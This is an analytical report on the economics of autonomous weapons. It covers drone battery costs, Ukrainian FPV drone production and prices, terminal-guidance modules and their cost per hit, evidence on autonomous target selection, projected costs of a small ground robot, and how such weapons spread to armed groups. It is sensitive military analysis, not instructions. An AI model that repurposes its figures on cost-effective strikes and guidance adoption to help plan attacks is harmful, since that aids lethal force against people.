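Small drones also drain their batteries quickly. A grid battery usually takes two to four hours to empty, while a racing drone can empty its battery in about five minutes. Cells that release energy so fast need thinner electrodes and more metal to carry the current, so they cost more and store less energy per kilogram. BNEF's average price is therefore too low for drone batteries, but the two prices should move in the same direction because the batteries share materials and much of their manufacturing.

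Even so, a rough calculation shows how little the cells cost. The camera drone in the section on computing, which flies for 46 minutes, has a 77 watt-hour battery:

0.077 kWh × $117 per kWh = $9

A spare battery for such a drone sells for around $200, or about $2,600 per kilowatt-hour. At the nickel-based price, it would cost $10. The difference covers the casing, the electronics, and the margins of the maker and the shop. Ziegler and Trancik similarly found that academic researchers who ordered a few cells paid far more than the industry average. An armed group that buys its batteries in shops also pays retail prices, which depend little on the price of lithium.

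### Why weight matters more than price

The same drone weighs about 900 grams, of which the battery makes up about 335. A buyer who wants more flight time could fit a bigger battery, but the drone then has to lift it. With the same rotors, the power needed to hover rises with weight to the power of 1.5, so

flight time ∝ battery energy / (total weight)^1.5

The table applies this to the camera drone. It assumes that the frame and motors could carry any extra weight without being strengthened, which makes the heavier batteries look better than they would be in practice.

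| Change | Cost of battery at $117 per kWh | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9 | 46 minutes |
| Battery price halves | $4.50 | 46 minutes |
| Battery twice as heavy | $18 | 57 minutes |
| Battery 3.3 times as heavy | $30 | 60 minutes |
| Twice the energy per kilogram | $18 | 92 minutes |

This drone can fly for at most sixty minutes with its present type of cell. Beyond that limit, each extra gram of battery takes more energy to carry than it supplies, however cheap it is. Only cells that store more energy per kilogram can raise the limit.

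The energy that batteries store per kilogram improves slowly. Ziegler and Trancik found that the best cells on the market stored about 80 watt-hours per kilogram in 1991 and more than 250 in 2018. That is a threefold gain, or about 4 percent a year, a rate at which energy per kilogram doubles about every 16 years. The price of cells fell 41-fold over the same period.

Larger one-way attack drones avoid the problem by burning petrol. A kilogram of petrol contains about 12,000 watt-hours of energy, and even a small engine that wastes four fifths of it gets roughly ten times as much work per kilogram as the best battery.

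BNEF's prices are more relevant to ground robots, which can carry heavy LFP packs. At the average price, a two-kilowatt-hour pack costs $234, down from about $3,000 in 2010 in today's money. In North America it would cost $290. China makes three quarters of all batteries sold (McCarthy 2026, *Chart*), so Chinese export restrictions could affect supply for some buyers more than a further 5 percent price increase would.

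Cheaper batteries do little to favour autonomy, because piloted drones need batteries just as much. But the 15-watt computer used for autonomy shortens the camera drone's flight from 46 minutes to 40, which offsets more than three years of improvement in battery energy per kilogram.

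## Ukraine's drones: what autonomy adds to the price of a weapon

Ukraine made roughly 7 million small drones from 2023 to 2025 and was on course to make another 8 to 9 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2026. A typical FPV still costs $300 to $400, only a little less than in 2023. Final-approach guidance adds about 10 to 20 percent to the price, and a small improvement in the hit rate is enough to offset the added cost.

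### Output and prices since 2022

Seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year. In November 2026, Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones that year, not counting bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors.

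| Year | Output | What the figure covers | Total to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,000 | Drones | 5,000 |
| 2023 | 600,000 | Small drones | 0.6 million |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | Small drones | 2.8 million |
| 2025 | 4.5 million | FPVs | 7.3 million |
| 2026 | 8 to 9 million | FPVs (estimate) | about 16 million |

Firsov's estimate is unofficial, but it fits the other evidence. In July, President Zelensky said Ukraine was producing 10 million drones of all types a year and aimed to reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In August, the head of an arms makers' association said that more than 160 companies could together make over 8 million FPVs a year (RBC-Ukraine, *Як FPV-дрони створили в Україні нову оборонну галузь*).

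The army receives fewer drones than these totals suggest. It got about 3 million FPVs in 2025, of which the defence ministry's procurement agency was due to deliver 2.4 million, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025). Volunteers and individual brigades also buy drones directly, which may explain part of the gap. The 4.5 million figure may also be too high, since it matches the official forecast for the year.

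Deliveries are also rising quickly. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones by October as in the same period of 2025. That is a rise of about 270 percent in deliveries, not the 370 percent rise in production given in the headline. If FPV deliveries grew at the same rate as those of other drones, the agency would receive nearly 9 million FPVs this year.

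Prices are harder to track than output. Press reports in 2023 commonly put a basic FPV drone at $400 to $500. Later estimates come from Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost* and Just Security. Prices for specific models are in Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025), Koval's *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (2026), razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* and TechRadar's *Cheaper than an iPhone*.

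| Date | Type of FPV | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Basic | $400–500 |
| Early 2025 | Typical | about $400 |
| September 2025 | Mid-sized, with final-approach guidance | UAH 18,500 ($448) |
| April 2026 | Mid-sized, one maker's model | UAH 15,800 ($360) |
| April 2026 | Mid-sized, whole market | UAH 10,000–35,000 ($230–800) |
| 2026 | Typical | $300–400 |
| July 2026 | Night version, with thermal camera and guidance | UAH 48,000 (about $1,100) |
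| August 2026 | Larger, with guidance and a longer range | $500 (reported) |

From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, total output grew about twelvefold. Taking the middle of each range, the price of a typical FPV fell from $450 to $350:

doublings = log2(7.3 / 0.6) = 3.6

price ratio = 350 / 450 = 0.78

price ratio per doubling = 0.78^(1/3.6) = 0.93

The result is a learning rate of about 7 percent, or a couple of percentage points more after adjusting for US inflation. Because the price ranges are wide, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 13 percent. At the 20 percent rate that many forecasters assume, a typical FPV would have cost about $200 by early 2026.

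### Why the price fell so little

One reason is that by 2023 factories had already made most of an FPV's parts, including its cameras, motors and batteries, in great numbers for phones and hobbyists. Ukraine's orders added proportionally much less to the world's total output of those parts than to the number of FPVs, so a learning curve for the parts would predict only a modest fall in price.

Parts that Ukrainian firms had only recently begun to make fell in price by about 50 percent on average in two years. This figure covers locally made motors, frames, propellers and similar components. It comes from a graph shared by the Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash and described in Isegoria's *“All-Ukrainian” FPV drones?*, a blog post that reproduces an article on the subject. The price of the finished drone fell much less, because other costs rose and buyers were getting more for their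 money.

Valerii Zarubin, co-founder of the Ukrainian drone maker BlueBird Tech, told Koval that his firm had grown for two years but was still constrained by time and money. Wages have risen sharply because experienced staff are scarce. A single large factory would be an easy target for Russian missiles, so firms spread production over dozens of small workshops, each with its own overheads. Components can take up to six months to arrive, and makers pay for them in advance, partly with loans at 2 to 7 percent interest a month. If a maker borrowed the whole cost of a batch for six months, interest would add 13 percent at the lower rate and 50 percent at the higher one. Such costs could easily cancel out the savings from several years of falling component prices.

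State purchasing rules may also slow price cuts. Before selling to the army, a maker submits a detailed breakdown of its costs to an approved institution, which validates the price under a government method (LB.ua, 2026). A price based on declared costs gives a maker less reason to cut them. Competition has helped where the ministry has used it. *MoD Defence Procurement Agency saved nearly UAH 511 million*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes tenders in which eight firms competed to meet a specification, instead of the ministry ordering a named model. In one FPV tender, the winning bid was UAH 120.1 million, 32 percent below the expected cost, according to the Ukrainian outlet Mezha. The saving depends on how realistic the ministry's expectation was, but it suggests that some makers had room to charge less.

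Manufacturers have spent much of the remaining saving on better features. FPVs of 2026 often carry more and fly further than those of 2023, and many have digital radio links that are harder to jam. The most expensive mid-sized models cost 3.5 times as much as the cheapest. TechRadar credits economies of scale for the $500 price of the larger FPV, which flies several times as far as older types. A buyer in 2026 could therefore get a much better drone for about what a basic one cost in 2023, a pattern also seen in phone cameras and small computers.

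The average price per drone may have fallen much more steeply, but a change in the mix of drones could explain that. In the first half of 2026, the procurement agency signed drone contracts worth UAH 333.6 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, according to *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026) from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. By October it had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. If both ratios held for the same months, the average price fell by almost two thirds. The agency also buys long-range drones that cost hundreds of times as much as an FPV, so a modest shift towards FPVs would lower the average a great deal without any single model getting cheaper.

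A drone's price also depends heavily on who makes it. Zarubin's mid-sized FPV costs about $360, while drones of the same size in a recent American procurement contest cost around $5,000 to produce. He attributes the difference to higher profit margins, slower development and approval, and a preference for parts made outside China. Some small states may therefore pay far more than Ukraine for similar hardware.

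### Jamming and the last seconds of an attack

An FPV pilot needs the radio link most at the end of an attack, when it is most likely to fail. By then the drone is flying low and is at its furthest from the pilot. Jammers are often on or near the vehicles they protect, so their interference gets stronger as the drone approaches. A pilot who loses the video feed two seconds before impact will probably miss a moving truck.

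Final-approach guidance covers this gap by letting the drone finish the attack without the link once the pilot has marked a target on the screen. In the version made by The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company founded in 2023, the pilot can still intervene, according to a November 2025 report by the Kyiv School of Economics. Missiles have used similar technology since the 1970s, but it was too expensive for a weapon costing a few hundred dollars. UAS Vision's *Kyiv’s Drone Suppliers Ramp Up Production of Cheap EW-Proof Computer-Guided Drones*, which reproduces a 2024 Wall Street Journal report, describes how companies moved the task to a small, cheap computer. Early versions followed a patch of the image and could lose a target in shadow or under trees, but later ones handle these conditions better.

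Pilots also counter jamming by spreading their signals over a much wider range of frequencies, and Molloy reports that jamming along the front still doesn't cover the whole range. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio, so a jammer can't affect the link. The procurement agency received 374,000 of these in 2025, according to *Ministry of Defense allows adjustment of contract prices for fiber-optic drones* (2026), a Censor.NET report. By April 2026 it had received more than 92 percent of that number again, at about three times the 2025 monthly rate.

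The cable solves different problems from guidance. It gives the pilot a clear picture throughout the flight, but it adds weight, can snag, and has been in short supply. Component prices jumped so sharply in early 2026 that the ministry let makers adjust the prices in existing contracts. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total* (2026) reports that the price spikes had put deliveries at risk. Expensive cable makes guidance more attractive, even if the guidance module gets no cheaper.

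### What guidance costs and how well it works

The lowest reported price for a guidance module is $50. This figure seems to come from Le Monde, which, according to RBC-Ukraine, put the price of The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100, or less than 10 percent of the price of a typical FPV drone. That percentage looks too low, since $50 is 12.5 percent of the price of a $400 drone and $100 is 25 percent. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) gives a price of about $70, and UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* gives less than $100.

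The company usually gives the added cost of guidance as a percentage. In July 2025 it said that guidance raised the cost of a drone by 10 to 20 percent, according to Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025). By September it put the figure at about 10 percent. For the mid-sized drone that then sold for $448 with guidance, a 10 percent increase is about $41. A price of $50 for guidance is therefore plausible in a large order, but $100 is a safer assumption for a small one.

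At these prices, onboard computing for this one task is already a minor expense for Ukraine, so further price drops would save little. If a $70 module halved in price, a guided FPV would cost $35 less, a saving of about 7 percent.

The evidence that guidance works is much weaker than the evidence on price:

| Who reported the result | What they reported |
|---|---|
| The Fourth Law, July 2025 | 2 to 5 times as many successful missions |
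| The Fourth Law, September 2025 and 2026 | 2 to 4 times the effect |
| Early trials | 10 hits in 10 launches |
| One brigade, first 20 uses in combat | About 50 percent success |
| One brigade, preliminary data | Hit rate up from 20 to 80 percent |

None of these is an independent test. Ten trial launches are too few to distinguish a perfect system from one that misses a quarter of the time, which would still hit every target in about one of every 18 sets of ten launches. With ten successes in twenty combat uses, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent. The drop from 100 percent in trials to 50 percent in battle is more informative, because it suggests that the enemy, the weather and the pilots' inexperience matter as much as the software.

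The rise from 20 to 80 percent is the most impressive result and the least well documented. DroneXL does not name the brigade or give the number of flights. Units that adopt a new module first may also have the best pilots, and they may save it for targets where it is likely to work. A fair test would assign guided and unguided drones at random to similar targets, but few commanders would want to do that during a war.

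Ukrainian units earn points for confirmed strikes and exchange them for equipment on a state marketplace. According to The Fourth Law, strikes with its module earn extra points, each worth about UAH 10,000, or more than half the price of the drone that Ukrainska Pravda described. A unit may therefore gain from using it even if the unit's hit rate hardly changes. Roughly 20 brigades had adopted the module by the time of UAS Vision's article, but this is only modest evidence that the guidance works.

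### When autonomy pays for itself

A buyer can judge guidance by the cost of each successful strike:

cost per hit = price of drone / success rate

If guidance raises the price by a proportion a and multiplies the success rate by g, the cost per hit becomes

price × (1 + a) / (success rate × g)

This is lower than before whenever g is greater than 1 + a, which means that autonomy must raise the success rate by a larger proportion than it raises the cost. If the cost rises by 10 percent, for example, a success rate of 20 percent only has to rise above 22 percent.

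DroneXL (2026) calculates that guidance cuts the cost of each successful strike by roughly 40 to 70 percent, but cautions that the calculation uses the maker's figures, not independent test results. The saving depends on how often ordinary FPVs succeed, and estimates of that rate differ. According to the Kyiv School of Economics, Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces put the average cost of damaging a target with a drone at $850, which would mean a 47 percent success rate for a $400 drone. The same report says that FPVs hit 30,000 to 45,000 targets a month, but Molloy puts consumption at more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, which implies a success rate of at most 15 to 23 percent.

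The lower rate is probably more accurate for FPVs, because the $850 average also covers other drones, including bombers that fly many missions. But some of the 200,000 drones may have broken or been used for training, so the rate could be somewhat higher than 23 percent. The table shows both baselines for a $400 drone.

| Assumptions | Price with guidance | Success rate | Cost per hit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
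| Cost up 20%, success doubles | $480 | 20% → 40% | $2,000 → $1,200 | −40% |
| Cost up 10%, success quadruples | $440 | 20% → 80% | $2,000 → $550 | −73% |
| $100 module, 50% success in combat | $500 | 20% → 50% | $2,000 → $1,000 | −50% |
| The same, with a higher baseline | $500 | 47% → 50% | $850 → $1,000 | +18% |

In the last row, guidance raises the cost per hit because pilots who already succeed almost half the time have less to gain. The largest claimed improvements are also impossible for such pilots, since quadrupling a 47 percent success rate would put it above 100 percent. Even for pilots who succeed 20 percent of the time, a fivefold gain would mean never missing.

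The rule can also be put in terms of failures. Guidance helps only when a drone would otherwise have missed in the last stretch. If p is the success rate without guidance, the share of failures it has to rescue to break even is

a × p / (1 − p)

If a drone succeeds 20 percent of the time and an autonomy module adds 10 percent to its cost, the module must turn 2.5 percent of failures, or one in 40, into successes to keep the cost per success from rising. With a $100 module and a success rate of 47 percent, the threshold is 22 percent of failures. Jamming and lost signals are common near the front, so a module would almost certainly meet the first threshold there. It might not meet the second on a quiet stretch of the front, or for a group fighting an enemy that has no jammers.

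Guidance looks better when other costs are counted. The crew's time and the warhead cost the same with or without it, so the module raises the cost of the whole attack by a smaller proportion than it raises the price of the drone. Ukraine is short of soldiers, so a commander might accept a higher price per hit if each crew could hit more targets. But guidance should be compared with the best alternative, and where fibre-optic drones are available at a reasonable price, its advantage over them may be small.

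### Do better defences make drones more expensive?

Jack Watling and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, doubted that effective drones would stay cheap. The Economist's *How cheap drones are transforming warfare in Ukraine* (2024) reported their argument, based on Ukrainian military data, that an FPV drone needs expensive extras to have a good chance of reaching and destroying an armoured vehicle. These include sensors for night missions, a radio that resists interference and enough power to lift a heavy charge. As armies improve their defences, basic drones stop getting through and effective ones cost more.

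Manufacturers' prices seem to contradict this. Two years after the article appeared, a typical FPV cost no more than before, even though jamming had expanded hugely. Guidance adds 10 to 20 percent to the price rather than doubling it, and many components have halved in price. Militarnyi's *The Fourth Law Attracts Axon Investment to Advance AI Drone Solutions* repeats the company's claim that guidance gives two to four times the effect for about 10 percent more money.

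But typical prices aren't enough to judge RUSI's argument, which was about drones that can do a particular job. The night-capable FPV with guidance costs about $1,100, roughly three times the price of a typical FPV. Much of the difference is probably the price of a thermal camera, which a buyer needs to attack at night. By the break-even rule, such a drone has to succeed about three times as often as a typical one, unless the alternative is not attacking at night.

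The targets have changed as well. Firsov says that Russian assault groups used to have 30 to 50 soldiers and now have two to four. An FPV attacking two men on foot needs a smaller charge than one attacking a tank, so many of the drones Ukraine buys don't need some of the features on RUSI's list. The average price may have stayed low partly because cheap drones drove armoured vehicles away from the front.

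I think RUSI was right that defences raise the price of a drone that can overcome them, but it underestimated how fast manufacturers could make the extra features cheaper. Jamming was the easiest defence to overcome because the solution was mostly software. Physical defences such as nets, guns and interceptor drones may be harder to overcome with a $70 module. An attacker might have to send more drones or build faster ones, and both cost money.

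### Drones that choose their own targets

As of late 2026, there is good evidence that Ukraine uses final-approach guidance widely, but much less evidence that either side regularly uses drones that select their own targets. The Fourth Law's plan has five levels, of which the first is guidance to a target the pilot has picked and the third is autonomous target selection. When the Kyiv School of Economics described the plan in November 2025, the company had put only the first level into service. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, also found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify the target.

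In 2023 the developers of a Ukrainian drone told New Scientist that it had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian attack drone that could search for and select targets by itself. Outsiders can't easily check such claims, because a video of a drone diving at a truck looks much the same whether a pilot or the software picked the truck. To be sure, they would need the crew's account or the drone's records.

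Other well-publicized examples fall short of the definition. By September 2025, Ukrainian crews had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times to coordinate a reconnaissance drone and two bombers. People set the area of the attack, the reconnaissance drone planned the route, and the bombers worked out the order in which to drop their munitions. The drones coordinated with one another, but the published description doesn't show that they chose what to hit. *Ukraine's Drone War* (Kasapoğlu) reports that Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position in April 2026 using only drones and ground robots. That kept infantry out of danger, but people may still have chosen every target.

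Kasapoğlu, writing in mid-2026 for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, finds that in some missions people now remain part of each decision to strike, while in others they supervise, authorize, or step in only at critical points. Supervision can mean approving every target or just being able to stop an attack, and a weapon can be autonomous only in the second case.

Hardware prices probably don't explain why target selection has lagged behind guidance. The Kyiv School of Economics judged existing processors and sensors good enough for drones to detect and recognize targets. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian target-recognition software that developers can use on several kinds of drone. DroneXL was less optimistic in 2025, citing hardware limits and saying full autonomy was years away. But full autonomy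 also requires a drone to find its way to the battlefield and cope with whatever it meets there, which is much harder than picking out a vehicle on an open road.

For that simpler task, a buyer who already has a camera and a guidance module may need little or no extra hardware. The remaining costs come from collecting images and from training and testing the software, and an army can spread them over millions of drones. If those costs came to $20 million, they would add $20 to the price of each drone in an order of a million, but $20,000 in an order of a thousand. A small buyer would therefore depend on someone else to develop the software.

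## How soon the parts become affordable: a combined estimate

A small commercial ground robot, including sensors, computer and battery, costs roughly $3,400 in late 2026. Its price fell below $5,000, which the US military has planned to pay for an expendable drone, in about 2024. It should fall to $2,300, the military's target for bulk orders, in about 2033. It will probably never fall to the roughly $500 that Ukraine pays for a small drone with final-approach guidance, because much of the price covers things whose costs don't follow the electronics market.

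### A robot as a sum of parts

The price of the robot t years from now is

total = F + Σ Pᵢ · (1 − rᵢ)^t

where Pᵢ is today's price of each part, rᵢ is the yearly rate at which that price falls, and F is a fixed remainder for the frame, motors, labour, testing and training of the software. All prices are in 2026 dollars, and the robot is unarmed.

| Item | Price in late 2026 | Yearly fall, slow case | Central case | Fast case |
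|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-class lidar | $720 | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Onboard computer | $399 | 21% from 2028 | 38% from 2028 | 62% |
| Battery, 2 kWh | $234 | 4% | 8% | 13% |
| Thermal camera | $200 | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| Ordinary cameras | $40 | none | none | none |
| Remainder | $1,800 | none | none | none |
| Total | $3,393 | | | |

The lidar rates all assume Hesai's learning rate of 35 percent. Cumulative output doubles every two years in the central case, every year in the fast case (roughly the pace of 2026) and every four years in the slow case. The central battery rate is the average since 2018, and the fast one is the rate for cells between 1992 and 2016. The central rate for thermal cameras is a guess between zero, because retail prices have been flat, and the 22 percent a year at which prices for Raytron's detectors once fell. The slow case halves the growth in output, which roughly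 halves every rate.

The computing rates are for a fixed recognition task, with a minimum of $35 for any complete computer. In all but the fast case, the memory shortage keeps the price flat until 2028. Even this may be optimistic, since it assumes that someone will sell the same performance for less as newer hardware comes out. 凤凰网 reported that in July 2026 NVIDIA instead raised the bulk price of one of its oldest robot modules from $99 to $199. According to ServerNews, the company had already wound down sales of models that use an older type of memory.

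The remainder is the least well-supported number in the table. Hesai says that motorized joints usually make up more than half the cost of materials in a humanoid robot. A wheeled robot needs far fewer motors, but it still has to be built and tested. The estimate includes $1,600 for the frame, motors and labour, and $200 for testing and training. The $200 is the illustrative $20 million from the Ukrainian example divided among 100,000 machines.

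Cheaper electronics do little to reduce that second sum. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study that uses autonomous drones as its example, Steckler (2026) identifies eight bottlenecks. Testing and integration are two of them, and several others, such as bureaucracy and cultural inertia, have nothing to do with hardware.

### Why the total stops falling

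| End of year | Slow case | Central case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $3,390 | $3,390 | $3,390 |
| 2028 | $3,130 | $2,910 | $2,500 |
| 2030 | $2,870 | $2,530 | $2,210 |
| 2035 | $2,470 | $2,160 | $1,980 |
| 2040 | $2,270 | $2,030 | $1,920 |

In every case the total approaches $1,875, the sum of the remainder, the ordinary cameras and the cheapest possible computer. Halving the price of all the parts today would save $800, or 23 percent of the robot's price. In the central case, a halving in 2035 would save only $180, or 8 percent.

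Power stations have the same problem. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) splits the cost of American coal-fired electricity into coal, construction and several smaller items. Construction costs followed long trends, but the price of coal fluctuated with no lasting trend. Cheaper power stations could therefore lower the cost of electricity only until the price of coal set a floor.

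### Three price thresholds

The Pentagon has published unusually clear figures for what it will pay for drones it expects to lose. Its Drone Dominance Program set aside $1 billion for about 340,000 small attack drones over two years, according to Lopez (2025), in *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. It planned to pay $5,000 each for the first 30,000 and $2,300 each for the last 150,000. Because these prices are tied to quantities, they are better thresholds than a round number would be. The $500 threshold represents an army that buys millions of drones on a tight budget.

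| Threshold | Slow case | Central case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | passed | passed, in about 2024 | passed |
| $2,300 | 2039 | 2033 | 2030 |
| $500 | never | never | never |

The date when the robot's cost fell below $5,000 is approximate because robot-class lidar prices for 2024 are uncertain. Hesai's average price and customer mix suggest a lidar price of about $2,000, which would put the whole robot at about $4,800 that year. The robot almost certainly costs less than $5,000 by now, since even a buyer who had to pay double for every part would spend slightly less than that.

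This robot cannot meet the $500 threshold, but smaller machines can. A Ukrainian FPV drone with final-approach guidance already cost $448 in 2025, because it needs no lidar and has a much cheaper frame. Buyers satisfied with that kind of drone don't need to wait for cheaper parts.

The $2,300 threshold also matters less to small buyers than to large ones. A small state that wants 1,000 of these robots would pay $3.4 million today and $2.3 million in 2033. Few defence ministries would wait seven years to save $1.1 million. A buyer ordering 150,000 would save more than $160 million by waiting.

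The 2033 estimate has a wide margin of error. Suppose each part's price is as noisy as that of solar panels, and forecasters have only six years of data. The error formula from Lafond and colleagues then gives about a two in three chance that the robot reaches $2,300 between 2031 and 2035, if the errors for different parts are independent. They probably aren't, because the parts depend on many of the same chip factories, memory suppliers and Chinese exporters. If the forecasts for all the parts are off in the same direction, the range widens to 2031 to 2041. The range extends further after 2033 than before it because by then the total is falling by only about $60 a year, so a total $120 higher than forecast means a delay of about two years.

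If every price stopped falling for two years, as battery prices did for one year in 2026, the central date would move to 2035.

### Projections by others

The Pentagon's price schedule is a forecast that implies a learning rate of 20 percent, since the price falls by 54 percent as the number of drones grows from 30,000 to 340,000, or 3.5 doublings. That rate is the conventional assumption, but it is nearly three times what Ukraine's FPV makers achieved. At Ukraine's 7 percent, the last drones would cost about $3,900 rather than $2,300. American makers may learn faster than Ukraine's, though, because they are starting from much smaller output and higher prices.

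A full assessment has to wait for the final phase, which DefenseScoop reports should run from August 2027 to January 2028. The early signs are mixed. Officials originally expected the price to fall only after the second phase, according to DefenseScoop's account of the request to industry. After the second competition, in September 2026, they called the new drones "cheaper, more capable" and planned to buy about 60,000 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). They did not say how much cheaper. The improvement in performance is clearer, since all 11 models in the long-distance test flew 15 kilometres, while in the first competition only 24 percent had managed 10.

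Makers were supposed to deliver the first round of orders in full within four and a half months. After more than five months, they had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, and only three of 11 companies had finished, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). Roblin blames a shortage of sensors, motors, batteries and chips from outside China, which US law requires the makers to use. He also thinks American unit costs are approaching those in Ukraine and Russia. If he is right on both counts, supply may delay a buyer who refuses Chinese parts for longer than price does.

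In TechLetters' *Scaling to autonomous war drones* (2026), security researcher Lukasz Olejnik extrapolates a different quantity, the material cost of striking one Russian soldier with drones. Ukrainian officials and commanders put it at about $1,650 in 2024 and $878 to $1,000 in 2026. If that fall of 22 to 27 percent a year continued, the cost would be roughly $270 to $400 in 2030. Olejnik considers $500 to $900 more realistic because he expects the other side to respond with jamming, nets, camouflage and dispersed troops. Highly autonomous drones might bring the cost down to between $100 and $250, but probably not for long.

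The discount is sensible, and drone prices give another reason to distrust the trend. The price of a typical FPV fell by only 10 or 20 percent over those two years, while the cost per soldier fell by 40 percent or more. Most of the change must have come from something other than cheaper drones, such as better crews, easier targets or different counting. A learning curve for parts can't predict any of these. At the top of Olejnik's cautious range, the cost would hardly fall by 2030.

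Olejnik also thinks production-quality full autonomy could be possible around 2027. This will be one of the first of these predictions that anyone can check, although checking it won't be easy.

In the 1980s the American aerospace executive Norman Augustine noticed that the price of a fighter aircraft was rising exponentially, and joked that by 2054 the entire US defence budget would buy just one. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* quotes Dov Zakheim, a former Pentagon comptroller, who was puzzled in 2004 that smaller components and greater computing power had not at least held costs level. Its explanations include mergers among defence firms, contracts that reimburse a company's costs, and the military's process for setting requirements. These all belong to the remainder of the price, which for fighters has grown faster than the cost of electronics has fallen. Small drones have so far avoided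 this growth, perhaps because many armies buy them outside the usual procurement system.

Other researchers predict the direction of change but give no dates. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, attributes the spread of low-cost drones to sharp drops in the cost and weight of computing. *On the Horizon*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that changes in components continue to lower the barriers for terrorist groups. It also finds that terrorists' use of drones stays fairly stable for long periods and then changes in bursts. If so, a smooth price curve can show when a group could afford a machine but is a poor guide to when the group will start using it.

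Price forecasts with a longer record have been only moderately accurate. BloombergNEF's one-year battery forecasts missed by 8 percent on average. An error of that size in the price of every part would move the date when the parts reach $2,300 by less than a year, so the choice of long-run rates and of the remainder matters much more.

### What moves the date most

The table below changes one assumption at a time and shows when the robot then reaches $2,300, instead of in 2033.

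| Assumption changed | Less favourable | More favourable |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or 1 million machines share the cost of testing and training, instead of 100,000 | never | 2031 |
| Remainder rises or falls by 3% a year | never | 2031 |
| Remainder is 20% higher or lower | 2048 | 2030 |
| Buyer pays double for every part | 2039 | |
| Lidar falls by 10% or 35% a year | 2036 | 2031 |
| Computer falls by 21% or 62% a year | 2034 | 2033 |
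| Battery falls by 4% or 13% a year | 2033 | 2032 |
| Thermal camera falls by 5% or 22% a year | 2033 | 2032 |

The remainder matters far more than any part. If it were 30 percent higher, it would exceed $2,300 by itself, and the robot's total cost could never fall that low, even with free electronics. If the remainder rose 3 percent a year above inflation, the total would fall only to about $2,660 in the early 2030s and then start rising. Higher wages and interest costs have already cancelled out much of what Ukrainian drone makers saved on parts.

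The remainder could also fall. 刘 reports that Hesai had shipped only about 35,000 motorized joints by September 2026 and that its chief executive expects to ship at least 100,000 in 2027. Motors for robots may therefore be at the start of their own learning curve, much as car lidar was in 2022. If so, the central date is a little too late, because it treats the remainder as fixed.

Order size is a bigger problem for armed groups and small states. For a buyer of 1,000 machines, the $20 million comes to $20,000 each, so the price of the lidar hardly matters. The spread of finished software from larger countries could therefore bring forward the date when small buyers can afford these machines by decades, while cheaper sensors would bring it forward by a few years.

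Lidar is the only part that makes much difference to the estimate, and some robots can do without it. Leaving it out lowers today's total to about $2,670, and the total would then reach $2,300 sooner, in 2030. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity* warns that any formula for a technology's cost is likely to fail when the technology changes substantially, and a switch from lidar to cameras would be that kind of change.

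Computing has surprisingly little effect on the estimate, given how much of the argument about cheap weapons depends on it. If the onboard computer became free tomorrow, the robot would reach $2,300 only about six months sooner. So the estimate would hardly change even if the price of a robot's vision fell as fast as that of language models, which *The Price of Progress* puts at 5- to 10-fold a year. Cheap computing may well have got low-cost drones started, as the War College article argues. Better models could also matter a great deal by making the software cheaper to develop and test, but there is no good public data on how much they save.

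Several other inputs are too poor to use. The Ukrainian figures for cost per soldier cover only two years and come from people who run the drone programme. The makers' claims about hit rates are untested, and Raytron's price record is too short to use for anything but the fast case for thermal cameras. The data on the cost of testing and training are also poor, but leaving that cost out would mean assuming it is zero, which is certainly wrong.

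## Which armed groups and small states have obtained such weapons

Hundreds of armed groups have attacked with drones since 2020, but nearly all of those drones had human pilots or flew to fixed coordinates. At least one small state, Azerbaijan, owns an autonomous weapon, but Israel was already exporting weapons of that type in the 1990s, before autonomy components became cheap. A willing supplier and a reason to want autonomy have mattered more than the price of parts for both armed groups and small states.

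### Two theories of who adopts a weapon

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organization has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Aircraft carriers are demanding in both respects, and the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Suicide bombing costs very little but requires a group to recruit, train and think differently. Horowitz uses this requirement to explain why older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted suicide bombing, while al-Qaeda did.

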